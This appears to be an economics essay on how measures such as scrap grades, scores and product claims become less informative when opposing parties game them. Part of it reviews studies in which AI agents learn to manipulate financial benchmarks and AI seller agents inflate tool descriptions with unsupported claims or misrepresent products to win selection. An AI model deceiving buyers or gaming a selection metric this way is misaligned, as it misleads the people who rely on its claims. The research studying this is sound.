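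Manipulation also weakens when several traders share the same side. With λ and κ still equal to 1, a single trader with h = 1 buys at a speed of 1/2. If ten traders each hold a tenth of that contract, their combined speed is 1/11, because each bears the cost of its own purchases but receives only a tenth of the benefit.

Horst and Naujokat's result is more favourable than the worked model's in one important respect. They assume that costs depend on the traders' *net* orders, as if a clearing house matched their orders before they reached the market, so pushes that offset each other cost nothing. The scrap trade has no such clearing house, so restacking a load takes the same work wherever the mill points its cameras.

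Both traders in that model also push in the same way, by trading the share. By contrast, *No-Arbitrage Commodity Option Pricing with Market Manipulation* (2019) models a commodity producer who can move the final price by changing production, and a trader on the other side of a contract who can influence how volatile the price is. Their efforts don't cancel, and the producer can steer the final price to a level that makes her side of the contract profitable. In the numerical examples, both parties do better than they would with no contract if the trader sells it to the producer, and both do worse if the trader buys it. Opposite pushes on a number therefore don't necessarily cancel if the two sides can affect different aspects of it.

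### Simulations with only one manipulator

These models suggest that if two learning agents have opposite stakes in a benchmark, both should push hard and the benchmark should hardly move. The simulations by Shearer and colleagues come close to this setting but contain only one manipulator.

Their market is a continuous double auction, in which traders can post offers at any time and a trade happens as soon as two offers match. The asset's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000 over 10,000 time steps. The ten ordinary traders use "zero-intelligence" strategies. Each estimates what the asset will be worth to it at the end and offers to buy or sell at a price that differs from this estimate by a random amount of up to 1,000. The manipulator follows the same rule, then adds the offset that helps its outside contracts. Shearer and colleagues varied the market's volatility and the accuracy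 of the traders' information, and ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times.

The manipulator's profitable offset of 2,500 transferred money and also reduced the total surplus from trading, because the manipulator's bad prices led ordinary traders to take positions they wouldn't otherwise have wanted. The ordinary traders still came out ahead, at the expense of whoever held the opposite side of the manipulator's contracts, so they had no reason to avoid trading with it.

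The manipulator in those first experiments didn't learn, and its pricing rule took little account of the state of the market. When Shearer and Rauterberg added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, manipulation again reduced the surplus from trading itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites this work as showing that AI agents can learn to manipulate a financial benchmark. The work is good evidence for that, at least in a simple market, but the ordinary traders kept their zero-intelligence strategies, and still nobody in the market had a reason to push the benchmark the other way.

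A direct test of cancellation would add a second learning agent with the opposite contracts, so that a one-point rise in the benchmark would earn one agent 40 and cost the other 40. If the theory is right, both agents would choose large offsets, and the benchmark would on average be the same as without them. The agents might also trade with each other a lot, since one would bid too high and the other would ask too little, and the benchmark would include the prices of those trades. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

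Other recent work on learning agents and manipulation also does not cover this case. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) studies a reinforcement-learning trader that controls a language model, which writes social media posts for other traders to read. The trader learns to manipulate the sentiment of those posts for profit, but it has no rival with the opposite aim. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) does include such a rival, a learning agent that earns its reward by reducing another's. Both agents are market makers, traders that continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell. They compete over profits, though, and no shared benchmark determines a payment between them.

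*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated election market that partly resists manipulation. A "whale", a bettor with far more money than the rest and a biased view of the outcome, shifts the price roughly in proportion to its share of the market's capital. The other bettors then bring the price back, more slowly if they are stubborn or tend to follow the market price. This resembles cancellation, but the other bettors are trying to profit from better forecasts, not to move the price the opposite way. By contrast, the mill's agent would keep pushing after the grade had become accurate.

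A market's liquidity may not reveal that a push has gone unopposed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses a market maker who can't tell whether the buyer of a contract is an ordinary trader or someone planning to manipulate the price that settles it. In the model's equilibrium, the spread between the market maker's buying and selling prices doesn't widen, although one would expect the market maker to protect itself that way. The manipulation therefore appears harmless by the usual standard of liquidity, even though ordinary traders lose money.

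### What cancellation depends on

The pushes cancel only if the reader of the measure knows the difference between them, which is impossible if the agents' gaming abilities vary from load to load and nobody can observe them. Both agents must also have discovered how to push. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning agent discovered profitable price manipulation at intermediate volatility, even with quite limited training data, but the conventional method did better at low volatility. Two firms that use different methods could therefore be well matched in one market and badly matched in another.

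For their pushes to cancel, the agents must also have finished adapting to each other. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) reports simulations in which AI traders behaved roughly as theory predicted, but fell short of the prediction when there were many of them. Each trader's experiments added noise to prices, which made it harder for the others to learn. The simulations did not include agents manipulating a measure in opposite directions, but two agents experimenting with ways to push the same grade could plausibly disrupt each other's learning too.

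The form of the payment matters even if both agents are equally able and have learned everything they can. Suppose the mill pays a flat price plus a bonus of 0.5 for any load graded 3 or higher, and both gaming abilities are still 1. For a load with a true quality of exactly 3, it is worth spending up to 0.5, enough for a push of 1, to win the bonus or avoid paying it. If the seller expects the buyer to push by 0.6, it will match that. A buyer who foresees this will push slightly harder, and so on until the cost approaches 0.5 and one side gives up. The other side can then push less, which makes it worthwhile for the first to start again. No pair of fixed pushes is therefore an equilibrium. Each agent has to randomise its push so that the other can't predict it, and the pushes then cancel only by chance.

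A maximum grade can also keep equal pushes from cancelling. Suppose grades stop at 5, and the yard raises each grade by 1 before the mill's agent takes 1 off. If a load's true quality is 4, its grade goes up to 5 and back down to 4. If its true quality is 5, the grade can't go up, so it also ends at 4.

Finally, the trade must still be worthwhile to both sides after they pay for their pushes. If the mill would gain only 0.4 from buying a load priced at its true grade, spending 0.5 to keep the grade accurate leaves it 0.1 worse off than not buying. The mill will turn such loads away if it can, even though their grades would have been accurate.

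## When gaming ability is hidden and unequal

Suppose the mill buys from many yards, and some are much better than others at making a load look good. The mill knows how much yards inflate their grades on average, but not which kind of yard sent a given load. If it subtracts the average inflation from every grade, the skilful yards' grades will still be too high and the clumsy yards' grades will be too low.

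*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models borrowers who can distort the data behind a score, such as by spreading purchases over several credit cards so that each card looks less heavily used. When the lender sees the distorted data directly, there is exactly one equilibrium in linear strategies, in which borrowers distort in proportion to their ability. If all borrowers have the same ability, their data only shift by the same amount. If abilities differ, a borrower with good data and little ability can look the same as one with worse data and more ability.

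### Two hidden traits and one number

Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* gives a general account of the problem. Each agent has two hidden traits, its gaming ability and its *natural action*, which is what it would do if it had no reason to impress anyone. For a student, this could be the score they would get without cramming. An observer sees only the action the agent takes, and the agent benefits if the observer's estimate of its natural action is high.

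Trying to make a good impression doesn't always hide information. In models that follow Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling, the people the observer wants to reward find high actions easiest, so better people take higher actions and the observer can tell everyone apart. Frankel and Kartik contrast these with their own model, in which people have two hidden traits and those who find high actions easiest may simply be good at gaming.

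To see what the stakes do, write q for the natural action, g for gaming ability and x for the action the observer sees. In Frankel and Kartik's leading example, the agent chooses x to maximise

sE − (x − q)²/g,

where E is the observer's estimate of q and s is the stakes. Suppose the observer raises this estimate by k for each extra point of x. An extra point then earns the agent sk and costs it 2(x − q)/g, so the agent stops when

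x − q = skg/2.

The observer in turn sets k to the slope of the best straight-line prediction of q from x, which is Cov(q, x)/Var(x). If q and g are independent and each has a variance of 1, this gives

k = 1/(1 + (sk/2)²).

With s = 4, the solution is k = 1/2. Each agent pushes by g, so x = q + g, and natural actions account for half of the variance in what the observer sees. With s = 20, the solution is k = 1/5 and x = q + 2g, so natural actions account for a fifth of the variance and gaming ability for the rest.

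The observer trusts the action less at the higher stakes, which weakens the incentive to push. But the incentive remains stronger than it was at the lower stakes. If it fell back to its earlier level, the action would be as informative as before, and the observer would have no reason to trust it less.

Adding observers can have the same effect as raising the stakes. Suppose only a lender reads people's credit scores, and then landlords and employers start reading them too. If this raises the stakes from 4 to 20, the scores become less informative for everyone, including the lender. The landlords and employers gain some information, but they have no reason to consider what the lender loses. Frankel and Kartik describe this as an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than those who cause it. A mill that shares its grades with other mills could similarly make its own grades less informative,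 because the yards would have more customers to impress.

### An exam that became more informative

The best field evidence on this theory counts against the view that higher stakes always ruin a measure. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied Brazil's ENEM, a national exam that began as a way to compare high schools. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with it, some of them years before others. Most Brazilian students attend college close to home, so at any given time the exam mattered a great deal to students in some states and very little to similar students in others.

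When the universities adopted the exam, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%. Private-school students' scores rose, especially at schools that specialised in test preparation. One would expect this if richer students had a higher gaming ability. But the scores' correlation with staying in college and graduating also rose, by roughly 10–30% depending on the outcome. It rose even among students on the same college programmes, so high scorers getting into better programmes can't fully explain the increase. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students had only recently started work.

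These results are compatible with the model's prediction that scores will be less informative about what students would have done without the incentive. Colleges, however, care about how well students will do later. Reyes and colleagues found that private-school students improved on a wide range of skills, especially those that better predicted college outcomes. Some of the preparation was therefore real learning rather than a push. Gaming ability may also reflect traits that help at college, such as work ethic. If a college wanted students with a high q + g, x = q + g would be a perfect measure.

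This doesn't help the mill much, because a yard's skill at stacking doesn't add steel to the load. The gaming ability of the mill's own agent also affects the grade, and while a student's gaming ability is at least a fact about the student, the agent's is not a fact about the yard or the load.

### Adding an opponent

In the worked model, which is only an illustration, m = q + β(g_S − g_B). Suppose now that both gaming abilities vary from load to load and that the reader is an outsider, such as a bank that lends against scrap, who knows only their averages and how widely they vary. Let β = 1, and let q, g_S and g_B be independent, each with a variance of 1. Because they are independent, their variances add:

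Var(m) = Var(q) + β²Var(g_S) + β²Var(g_B) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

True quality therefore explains a third of the variance in the grades, or half if only the seller can push. The table also includes the case where the stakes triple, which multiplies the variance due to each agent's pushing by nine.

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities don't vary | 1 | 1 |
| Only the seller pushes | 1/2 | 1/10 |
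| Both push | 1/3 | 1/19 |

For example, suppose that a load's true quality is equally likely to be 4 (bad) or 6 (good), and that each side's gaming ability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that all three have a variance of 1. If only the seller games the grade, the possible grades are 5, 7 and 9. A load graded 5 must be bad and one graded 9 must be good, but half of all loads get a 7, and those are equally likely to be bad or good. If a buyer also games the grade, in the opposite direction, the possible grades are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Quality is then certain only for loads graded 2 or 8, which make up a quarter of the total. A load graded 4 is probably bad, but has a one in three chance of being good.

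The buyer has nevertheless done something useful. The lone seller's grades averaged 7, two points above the average true quality, and with the buyer they average 5, which is correct. *Opposition removes the average bias, but it leaves the variation between loads in place and may add to it.*

Whether that is an improvement depends on the reader. A reader who takes grades at face value and wants the average quality of a hundred loads is much better off with two agents. The gap between grade and quality has a variance of 2 for one load but 0.02 for the average of a hundred. A reader who already knew to subtract two points gains nothing from having two agents, and does worse on every decision about a single load.

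Each party is in a better position than the bank because it knows its own agent's push, while the bank knows neither. A mill that adds its agent's push back to the grade is left with q + g_S, which takes it from a third back to a half.

The calculation for β = 3 assumes that quality and ability vary smoothly. In the example with two possible values of each, tripling the stakes would help a careful reader, because a lone seller's four possible grades would be 7, 9, 13 and 15, and each could come from only one combination of quality and ability. The correlation would still be low, but the reader could work out both values from the grade. The quality of real loads presumably varies more smoothly than in this example.

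### When the two abilities rise and fall together

So far the two abilities have been independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the loads where the seller pushes hardest tend to be the ones where the buyer does too, and more of the pushing cancels. The variance of g_S − g_B is then 2 − 2ρ, and with β = 1 the share of variance explained by quality becomes

1/(1 + 2(1 − ρ)).

This share is 1/3 when ρ = 0, 5/6 when ρ = 0.9 and 1 when ρ = 1. With a lone seller it is 1/2, so adding an opponent makes the grade more informative only if ρ is greater than 1/2. The threshold is the same at any stakes, because β² multiplies the variance from pushing in both cases. But higher stakes magnify any remaining mismatch. When ρ = 0.9, raising β to 3 lowers the share from 5/6 to 5/14.

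The threshold does change if one side's ability varies more than the other's. Let σ_S and σ_B be the standard deviations of the two abilities. Adding the buyer reduces the variance from pushing if

σ_B² − 2ρσ_Sσ_B < 0, or ρ > σ_B/(2σ_S).

A buyer whose ability varies half as much as the seller's needs a correlation of only 1/4. If the buyer's ability varies twice as much as the seller's, no correlation is high enough.

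Abilities are most likely to be correlated when both sides rent the same AI model. An upgrade then reaches the yard and the mill together, and a model that works better on car bodies than on machine turnings might be better at gaming car bodies for either side. Some loads may also be easier for both sides to manipulate. A loosely packed load, for example, is easy for the yard to restack and gives the mill more choice about where to point its cameras. But sharing a model doesn't guarantee that ρ exceeds 1/2, because stacking and photographing are different jobs and one party may spend far more on computing than the other.

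Suppose a large firm deals with individuals, such as a national dealer buying used cars from the public. Its agent is probably about equally good at every purchase, while the sellers have anything from the latest model to no help at all. The dealer's agent therefore pushes the measure by nearly the same amount for every car. This can remove the average bias but not the differences between sellers, so quality still explains only half of the variance. If there are many dealers of varying ability and sellers choose between them more or less at random, the share falls to 1/3, as in the independent case. It would fall further if the most able dealers tended to meet the least able sellers, reaching 1/5 at ρ = −1.

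### When worse loads get better grades

Gaming ability can also be related to true quality, as with the sellers of poor products who buy fake reviews. A yard that sends rusty scrap may likewise have had plenty of practice at hiding rust. Suppose that only the seller pushes, that β = 1 and that g_S = 10 − 1.5q. The push then falls by 1.5 for each extra unit of quality, and

m = q + 10 − 1.5q = 10 − 0.5q.

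Each extra unit of quality lowers the grade by half a point. A load of quality 1 gets a 9.5 and a load of quality 5 gets a 7.5.

The stakes determine whether this happens. At β = 0.5, the push falls by only 0.75 per unit of quality, so the grade still rises by 0.25 and the ranking is right. At β = 2/3, the two effects cancel and every load gets a grade of 6.67 (pooling). Above 2/3, the ranking inverts. If a mill gradually raised its premium for good grades, the grades could therefore become less spread out, then identical, then reversed, with better loads graded lower.

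An inversion is hard to sustain because a reader who noticed it would stop paying extra for high grades, and sellers would lose their reason to inflate them. In Frankel and Kartik's model, when the reader's rule is the best response to the data it produces and pays more for higher values, those values must correlate positively with quality. The danger is greatest when a contract fixes β in advance or the reader keeps using an old rule.

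Whether the buyer's agent corrects an inverted ranking depends on how its push varies with quality. If it pushes equally hard on every load, all the grades fall by the same amount and the ranking stays inverted. But it may push harder on worse loads, because rust is easier to exaggerate when there is some to photograph. If the buyer's push falls by 1 for each extra unit of quality, the grade changes by 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 per unit and the ranking is correct again.

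### Opinions that cancel in an average

A recent theorem seems at first to give more reason for optimism about unequal abilities. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, study a platform that combines people's reported opinions into one consensus figure. Their model lets a person report a different opinion on each of several channels, but the main idea needs only one channel.

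Person i has a fixed private opinion θ_i and reports x_i. The consensus y is a weighted average of the reports, in which person i has weight w_i. Everyone knows the averaging rule, and they all report once, at the same time. Each person wants the consensus to be near their own opinion and finds it costly to misreport, so they minimise

½(y − θ_i)² + ½c_i(x_i − θ_i)².

The smaller c_i is, the more cheaply person i can lie. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that there is a unique equilibrium. If θ̄ is the average that honest reports would have given, the distortion in equilibrium is

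y − θ̄ = ΣK_i(θ_i − θ̄)/(1 + ΣK_i), where K_i = w_i²/c_i.

K_i measures person i's power to move the consensus. The distortion is zero exactly when K_i/w_i, this power per unit of weight, is uncorrelated with people's opinions, weighting each person by w_i. It doesn't matter how easily people can lie, or how unequal their ability is, as long as the most effective liars don't tend to favour one side.

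Suppose two people have equal weights and hold opinions of 0 and 10. If c = 1 for both, they report −2.5 and 12.5, and the consensus is 5, the same as if they had been honest. If c falls to 0.25 for the second person, they report −3.3 and 16.7, and the consensus rises to 6.7.

The individual reports remain misleading even when the average is right. Everyone reports an opinion at least as far from the consensus as the one they hold, so the platform overestimates how polarised people are. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's numerical examples, six people hold opinions between −1 and 1.5, and the one at 1.5 can lie most easily. That person reports 2.49 on one channel and 2.77 on the other, and the consensus is 0.231 instead of 0.083.

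When opinions are averaged, somebody with an opinion of 6 stops pushing upwards once the consensus reaches 6. With a traded score, such as the grade of a load of scrap, the yard always wants a higher grade and the mill always wants a lower one. This resembles the two-person example, with the parties permanently at opposite ends. Their pushes cancel only if they are equally able to game the grade, and there is no crowd of other people to make up for any difference in ability.

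The theorem also covers only a single figure, and it defines distortion as the gap between that figure and the average of honest reports. If everyone is sincerely wrong, the distortion is zero but the consensus is still wrong. Each grade also has to match the steel in its load. If one load's grade is two points too high and another's is two points too low, the month's average is unaffected, but the mill has overpaid one yard and underpaid the other.

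## When pushing costs nothing: sellers' claims and job applications

Restacking a load to hide rust takes work, which limits how far a yard pushes. But a language model can rewrite a product description or a job application in seconds, and a false sentence takes no longer to write than a true one. In the worked model, the seller's push of βg_S grows without limit as pushing takes less effort. If grades have a maximum, they eventually pool because every load gets the top grade.

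Economic theory makes fairly definite predictions about when claims that are free to make stop being informative. Experiments with AI agents that sell to other AI agents, and data from an online job market, only partly support them.

### Why a costly signal can work

In Spence's model of the job market, even something useless in itself can reveal an applicant's quality. Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and half are less able. An able applicant's work is worth $200 to an employer and a less able applicant's $100, so employers who can't tell them apart pay everyone $150. Applicants can tailor a cover letter to the job. Each point of tailoring costs an able applicant $1 in effort and a less able one $2, because the able applicant understands the job more quickly.

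Now suppose employers pay $200 to anyone whose letter scores at least 50 points and $100 to everyone else. A less able applicant would have to spend $100 on the letter to earn $100 more, and so would gain nothing. An able applicant spends $50 to earn the extra $100. Only able applicants write good letters, so the employers' rule identifies them correctly. The letter doesn't improve anyone's work, and it reveals ability only because a good letter costs able applicants less.

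Making tailoring proportionally cheaper for everyone changes little. If both costs halve, employers have to ask for 100 points instead of 50, and an able applicant still spends $50. The signal becomes less reliable when applicants can buy tailoring at the same price regardless of ability. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) studies this case in a model where workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. The table applies the idea to the cover letters.

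| Price of AI text per point | Points needed to prove ability | Cost to an able applicant | Able applicant's pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not for sale | 50 | $50 | $150 |
| $1.50 | 67 | $67 | $133 |
| $1.00 | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| $0.10 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |

At $1.50 a point, only less able applicants would want AI text, because able ones can write more cheaply themselves. A less able applicant could now buy a 50-point letter for $75, so such a letter no longer proves ability, and able applicants have to write better ones than before. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find a similar pattern with many levels of ability. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy nothing and work harder than they did before it existed, and employers can still identify everyone's ability. In the example, when AI text costs $1 a point or less, proving one's ability costs as much as it earns, so nobody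 benefits from doing it.

Real letters can't keep improving indefinitely. If the best possible letter scores 100 points, anyone can buy one for $10 when AI text costs 10 cents a point. Once everyone does, the letters pool and employers go back to paying everyone $150. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also assume that everyone is equally good at using AI. If some applicants were secretly better at it, letters would start to reflect that skill as well as ability long before the price reached zero, as happens with hidden gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model.

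### Claims that buyers can't check

A message is *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the recipient can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests overlap. Suppose an engineer advises a mill on what share of its budget to spend on a new furnace. The right share, q, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the engineer knows it. The mill wants to spend q, but the engineer wants it to spend q + 0.1.

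If the mill believed exact figures, the engineer would add 0.1 to every one. But the mill can believe a vaguer report, where "low" means that q is below 0.3 and "high" means anything else. It spends 0.15, the middle of the low range, after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. If q is 0.3, the engineer's ideal is 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so the engineer has no preference between the two reports. If q is below 0.3, the engineer prefers 0.15 and honestly says "low".

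More generally, if the engineer wants the mill to overspend by b, the line between "low" and "high" is at 1/2 − 2b. The low range shrinks as b grows. Once b reaches 1/4, the low range vanishes and the mill learns nothing from the engineer.

A seller who wants to be chosen regardless of quality shares even fewer interests with the buyer. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid call this *transparent motives*. If one description wins more customers than another, every seller will use it, whatever they sell. Different descriptions can therefore stay in use only if they attract customers equally well, but one that identified the best sellers would attract more.

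Pooled claims can also drive good products off the market, as George Akerlof argued in 1970 about used cars. Suppose half of all scrap loads are good. A good load is worth €400 to the mill, and its yard won't sell for less than €340. A bad load is worth €200 to the mill, and its yard will accept €150. If every yard describes its load as good, the mill will pay at most the average value, €300. Yards with good loads refuse to sell at that price. The mill then realises that any load on offer must be bad and pays no more than €200. Only the bad loads are sold, and for each good load left unsold, the mill and the yard miss out on a combined gain of €60.

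### AI agents selling to AI agents

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested these ideas with real products and AI agents on both sides of the market. The products are data tools, mostly scrapers, which collect information from web pages. An agent often has to choose among several such tools by reading their vendors' short descriptions.

The researchers took ten popular tools for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from an online store called Apify. For each platform, they chose thirty targets (products or accounts) and twelve fields, such as price, star rating or number of followers. Each pairing of a target and a field made one question, for a total of 360 per platform. Before any trading began, they ran every tool on every target and recorded which fields it returned, so they knew which questions each tool could answer.

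The best two tools on Amazon answered 92% and 83% of the questions, and four answered none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram, while a perfect buyer would reach 98% and 94%.

Each buyer agent was either Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 or Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw one question and ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, in random order, with no vendor names or prices. The session ended as soon as the agent called a tool, and the researchers looked up whether that tool would have answered the question.

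Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description but not change the tool itself. The seller saw the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real output record. It also saw all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions, which did not mention honesty or exaggeration, contained one goal: "Your objective is to be selected more often in the next round."

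All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, which was Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Combining these five models with two platforms and two buyer agents gave twenty markets. Each market began with the vendors' own descriptions, which the sellers then rewrote over nineteen rounds. Buyers answered all 360 questions in every round.

Tang and colleagues counted false claims in two ways. A claim is *unsupported* if the claimed field is missing from the output record that the seller saw, so this count measures honesty. A claim is *overclaimed* if the tool returns the field for fewer than half of the targets, so this count measures accuracy. A seller could therefore overclaim honestly if its sample record happened to include a bestseller rank but its tool usually failed to find one. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified which fields each description claimed.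 It was also one of the sellers, so it matters that another company's model, Claude Opus 5, agreed with at least 97% of its decisions on a random sample.

Sellers claimed more fields than the original vendors in all twenty markets, which the researchers call *toolflation*. Amazon descriptions started with an average of 0.4 overclaimed fields. By the last five rounds, the average was 0.9 to 1.6 for four of the seller models and 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the final round, Gemini's descriptions also averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8.

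### Sixteen markets that kept working and four that collapsed

In the sixteen markets with the other four seller models, buyers did about as well as before. Their success rate ended higher than it started in eleven markets and at most seven percentage points lower in the other five. The sellers often replaced vague descriptions with lists of specific fields, which helped buyers choose among the capable tools. The new descriptions contained more false claims than the originals, but many were more useful for choosing a tool and therefore more informative by the decision-based definition.

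The buyers' success hides a large shift in choices from some sellers to others. The table shows the share of choices that went to the most capable tool, averaged over the two buyer agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
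| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

With the first four models, the lost choices went mainly to other capable tools, so buyers were hardly affected. These averages can hide big differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the Amazon seller, Claude Code ended up choosing the best tool 90% of the time, but Codex chose it only 8% of the time.

Where Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the sellers, buyers' success fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. The sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the descriptions were nearly identical. In one round, six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. Buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61–79% of the time, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. The list order was random, so this was close to choosing at random. Between a quarter and two fifths of the choices went to tools that could answer fewer than one question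 in ten.

One of those tools was a database of contact details for Amazon sellers. It couldn't answer any of the 360 questions, and no buyer chose it while its description was accurate. In the fourth round, its seller agent presented it as a product scraper, and ten buyers chose it. In its best round, it was chosen 53 times. Twice the agent went back to describing a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing the tool until the agent copied the product scrapers again.

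### Why most markets didn't pool

According to the theory of transparent motives, all twenty markets should have pooled, meaning that sellers of good and bad tools would make the same claims. Every seller wanted to be chosen whatever its tool could do, sellers faced no penalty for false claims, and buyers couldn't check them.

Tang and colleagues credit the models' restraint, which can turn cheap talk back into a costly signal. Suppose that claiming a field brings a seller a gain of v, and that the model acts as if every claim it knows to be false cost it k. If k is greater than v, only sellers whose tools return a field will claim it, and buyers can believe them. As with the cover letters in Spence's model, the signal costs truthful sellers nothing but is too costly for dishonest ones. A smaller k would allow some exaggeration without making all descriptions alike. In Navin Kartik's 2009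 model, senders face a similar cost of lying but still inflate their messages.

Further tests fit this explanation. The researchers reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and different instructions for the sellers. With the original instruction, buyers facing Gemini sellers succeeded 41% of the time in the second half of the run. Adding one sentence that told sellers to describe only what their tools return raised this to 94%. Telling them instead that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen lowered it to 30%. Buyers facing GPT-5.6 Sol sellers succeeded 92–93% of the time under all three instructions. If k explains these results, an instruction can raise it a great deal in one model, while another model's k is high enough that this much pressure has little effect on buyers' success.

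But some sellers may have been honest because they had not discovered that lying increased sales. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so a seller couldn't compare its sales before and after it changed its description. It could see which rivals were popular, but when all ten sellers ran on the same restrained model, there may have been no successful lie to copy. The sellers also never saw the buyers' questions, so it was reasonable for an agent selling a contact database to advertise contacts in case some buyers wanted them.

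If this explanation is right, the sixteen markets may be less robust than they look. Sellers in a real marketplace would run on different models, and one dishonest seller might win enough customers that the others start imitating it. Tang and colleagues didn't test a market with mixed models.

The buyers did not adapt either, because each question came in a new session that ended before the buyer found out whether its tool worked. In the theory, buyers stop believing a claim once everyone makes it, but these buyers never had a reason to become sceptical. The four markets collapsed because sellers copied one another. Buyers who remembered their failures could have learned to avoid the useless tools, and a platform could help them by publishing its own records of what each tool returns. The fall to nearly random choice may therefore be smaller with more experienced buyers.

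The experiment also couldn't reproduce the last stage of Akerlof's argument, in which good sellers withdraw, because prices were equal and no tool could leave the store. The best tools stayed available even though they lost customers.

### Training models to win customers

The agents in Tang and colleagues' markets had fixed weights, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. Training on sales could push models further, because it would build a successful style of selling into those weights.

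El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 Amazon electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches from the product description. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, commented on the pitches and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model with one of two methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* adds a second task, predicting the customers' comments. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products and used GPT-4o to look for pitches that misrepresented the products.

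| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are preferences in head-to-head comparisons. The 14.0% rise, for Llama trained with text feedback, is from about 23 to about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. In one misleading pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material not listed in the product description.

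The gains carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). It is much less clear that deception produced those gains. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by a larger proportion than Llama's, but its pitches became hardly any more popular.

The results also depend on the task and the audience. When the researchers trained Qwen to write popular social media posts, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with text feedback. For Llama, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With a second simulated audience, which had demographic profiles instead of personalities, misrepresentation in sales again rose for both models under both methods, but disinformation in the election task didn't rise on average.

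Misrepresentation rose consistently but slightly in the sales task. In the tool market, switching from one commercial seller model to another made a far larger difference than training did in the sales task. That training made only one pass through the data, and no rivals learned in response. The simulated customers never received a product, so they couldn't find out that a pitch was false. El and Zou note that real customers could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabricated claims.

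### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The job market offers evidence from real buyers and sellers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022. In April 2023, the site added its own tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Employers can't see which workers use it.

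Galdin and Silbert measured how closely a proposal fits its job by having a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details of the job, and count double. The other four cover general qualities such as clear English. A proposal that nearly duplicates another by the same worker gets no credit for tailoring. The total score ranges from 0 to 18. Galdin and Silbert also estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

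Those proposals worked much like the letters in Spence's example. The longer a given worker spent on an application, the higher it tended to score. Workers who spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating, and accounting for time spent reduced the link between scores and good ratings by 41%. Employers therefore had good reason to value a tailored proposal, even though they had no use for the text itself.

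The table compares the period before ChatGPT with applications from late March 2024 onwards.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

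Effort predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but proposals no longer showed how much effort had gone into them. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. They averaged 11.9 points, in the range that had once marked the strongest applications.

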